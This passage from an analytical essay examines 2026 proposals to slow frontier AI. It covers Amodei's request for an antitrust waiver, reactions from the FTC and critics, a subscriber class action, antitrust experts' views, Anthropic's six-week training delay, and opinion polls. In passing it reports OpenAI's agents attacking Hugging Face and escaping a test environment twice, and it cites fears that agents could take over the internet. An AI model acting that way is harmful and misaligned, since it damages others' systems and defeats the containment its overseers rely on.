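Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption is the clearest test of acceptance, because he named a legal obstacle and asked the government to remove it. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts assess most cooperation under the rule of reason, which compares the benefits to competition with the harm. They condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without weighing the benefits. Courts can fine companies up to $100 million, and people who lose money because of a violation can sue for three times their losses.

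A judge might well see an agreement to improve AI models more slowly as an agreement to limit output. Safety would not be a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap engineering might endanger the public. The court held that competitors may not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

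Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a smaller danger than extinction, though he expected the possible damage to keep growing. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

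He recognised that this might be illegal. He wrote that the government did not need to join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

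The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because companies can share test methods or let in outside evaluators without agreeing on how fast to develop their models. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller likewise thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But Amodei also wanted limits on the speed of development, which carry the greatest legal risk.

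The first official response came on 15 September from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and that he did not name Anthropic. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as asking both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business from competitors.

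Critics outside the government also doubted the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place has the most to gain if everybody slows down. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

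Congress came closer to agreeing than the administration did. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year, before Amodei's essay. The exemption does not appear to have become law, but none of the other three demands has come as close to acceptance by people who could authorise it.

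At the end of September, the White House instead offered AI companies a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six companies signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

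### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies on the companies' own statements, most of them public, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's reply (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Musk and Hassabis had also publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared.

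The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control AI safety. They also accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, but they object that the companies did not wait for an answer.

The case looks difficult to win. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and courts do not infer one just because rivals behave alike or express the same opinion. Companies also have a well-established right to lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. Altman's remark about not waiting may be more useful to the plaintiffs than Amodei's request, because it suggests OpenAI meant to act without permission. But he was talking about safety work, and he did not promise to delay a model. No court seems to have ruled on the claims yet.

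### What the antitrust experts said

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety reasons. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) offered them two positions: that existing principles are enough, or that companies need an exemption or official guidance.

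The most common answer was that Congress should not create an antitrust exemption but that guidance would help. Several experts mentioned existing procedures that let companies describe a plan to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission and ask whether the agency would object. One warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, did not want agencies to weigh lost competition against safety, because they would then have to consider every other social goal that somebody thought important. One preferred that the government regulate frontier AI directly. At least one was open to an exemption, out of worry that explicit coordination without it would start a slippery slope.

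Hardly any of these experts would have changed the rule, because most thought the existing law could deal with honest cooperation. As a group, they seem to have more or less accepted the threat claim but seen no need for an exception. They advise on the law and cannot waive it, so their answers show informed opinion more than acceptance by an authority.

An exemption would not necessarily have been extraordinary either. Congress has exempted farmers' cooperatives and much of the insurance business from antitrust law for economic reasons. The Defense Production Act also protects companies that join government-approved voluntary agreements for national defence, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate. A president who used it to let AI companies slow down together would be applying an existing emergency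 law to a new issue, which is Floyd's third category. A narrow exemption passed by Congress would be closer to normal politics, even though it suspended a rule that binds the companies.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presents this as part of a renewed call for regulation. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

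Lifland and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the delay. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not from measurement, but such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues and its competitors have not stopped. The 2023 letter had asked every laboratory to pause for about four times as long.

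Anthropic's delay fails the rule-breaking test for an extraordinary measure, because no law required the company to train a model in December. Directors of American companies have wide discretion over such decisions, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated social purpose as well as profit. The delay also falls far short of Floyd's standard for non-state actors, which depends mainly on harm or violence.

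Bright includes established patterns of behaviour among the rules that securitization can break, so one could argue that a leading AI company breaks a rule when it deliberately stops for six weeks, since this departs from the pattern of its industry. But companies in other industries sometimes go further. In 1982 Johnson & Johnson made an unusual business decision to recall about 31 million bottles of the painkiller Tylenol after somebody had put cyanide in capsules in the Chicago area. AI companies have also stopped work for more immediate reasons. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped from a test environment again.

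The delay passes the action-and-justification test, since Anthropic changed its plans and gave the danger as its reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and that he asserts all will go well if everybody does their jobs. That optimism weakens the essay as a securitizing move, much as Sunak's reassurance weakened his 2023 speech.

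Anthropic can slow down by itself without breaking any rule, but the effect is tiny. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down might have a much larger effect, but they would risk violating antitrust law under the Sherman Act unless the government gave them permission.

### What the public said about slowing down

Opinion polls seem to show more public support for these measures than the refusals suggest. Within two weeks of the 2023 letter, the polling company YouGov asked Americans about a pause, and the research group Rethink Priorities soon asked a more neutral question. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned a poll that summer. In 2025, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute asked about related limits.

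| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Support for "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after a description of the letter and its warning of "profound risks" | 69% in favour |
| Rethink Priorities, 14–17 April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Support for a pause on certain AI research, in more neutral wording | 51% in favour, 25% against |
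| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Whether to slow down or speed up AI development | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

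Support for a pause was 18 percentage points lower in the Rethink Priorities poll than in the YouGov poll, although the two polls took place less than two weeks apart. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording, since YouGov first told people that more than a thousand technology leaders wanted a pause. Two of the five polls came from organisations that campaign for limits on AI. Gallup's result is more independent, but a person who wants to keep safety rules does not necessarily want to stop development.

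Even with these reservations, more Americans supported slowing AI than opposed it in every poll on the question. But most of the polls left out the drawbacks that politicians have to consider, such as the chance that China would take the lead. Respondents who approve of a pause also may not approve of emergency powers to enforce it.

No poll could authorise any of these measures, though public support can still matter if it changes how legislators vote. The pause needed the laboratories' consent or a new law, licensing needed approval from Congress, an international agency needed approval from governments, and the waiver needed approval from Congress or the antitrust authorities. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that government bodies divided AI into narrower problems according to their own responsibilities, while American scientific and technical organisations mostly described it as a threat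 to all of humanity. For the acceptance test, the senators' decision to put a narrow exemption into a defence bill is therefore better evidence than the YouGov poll in which 69 per cent of Americans said they wanted a pause.
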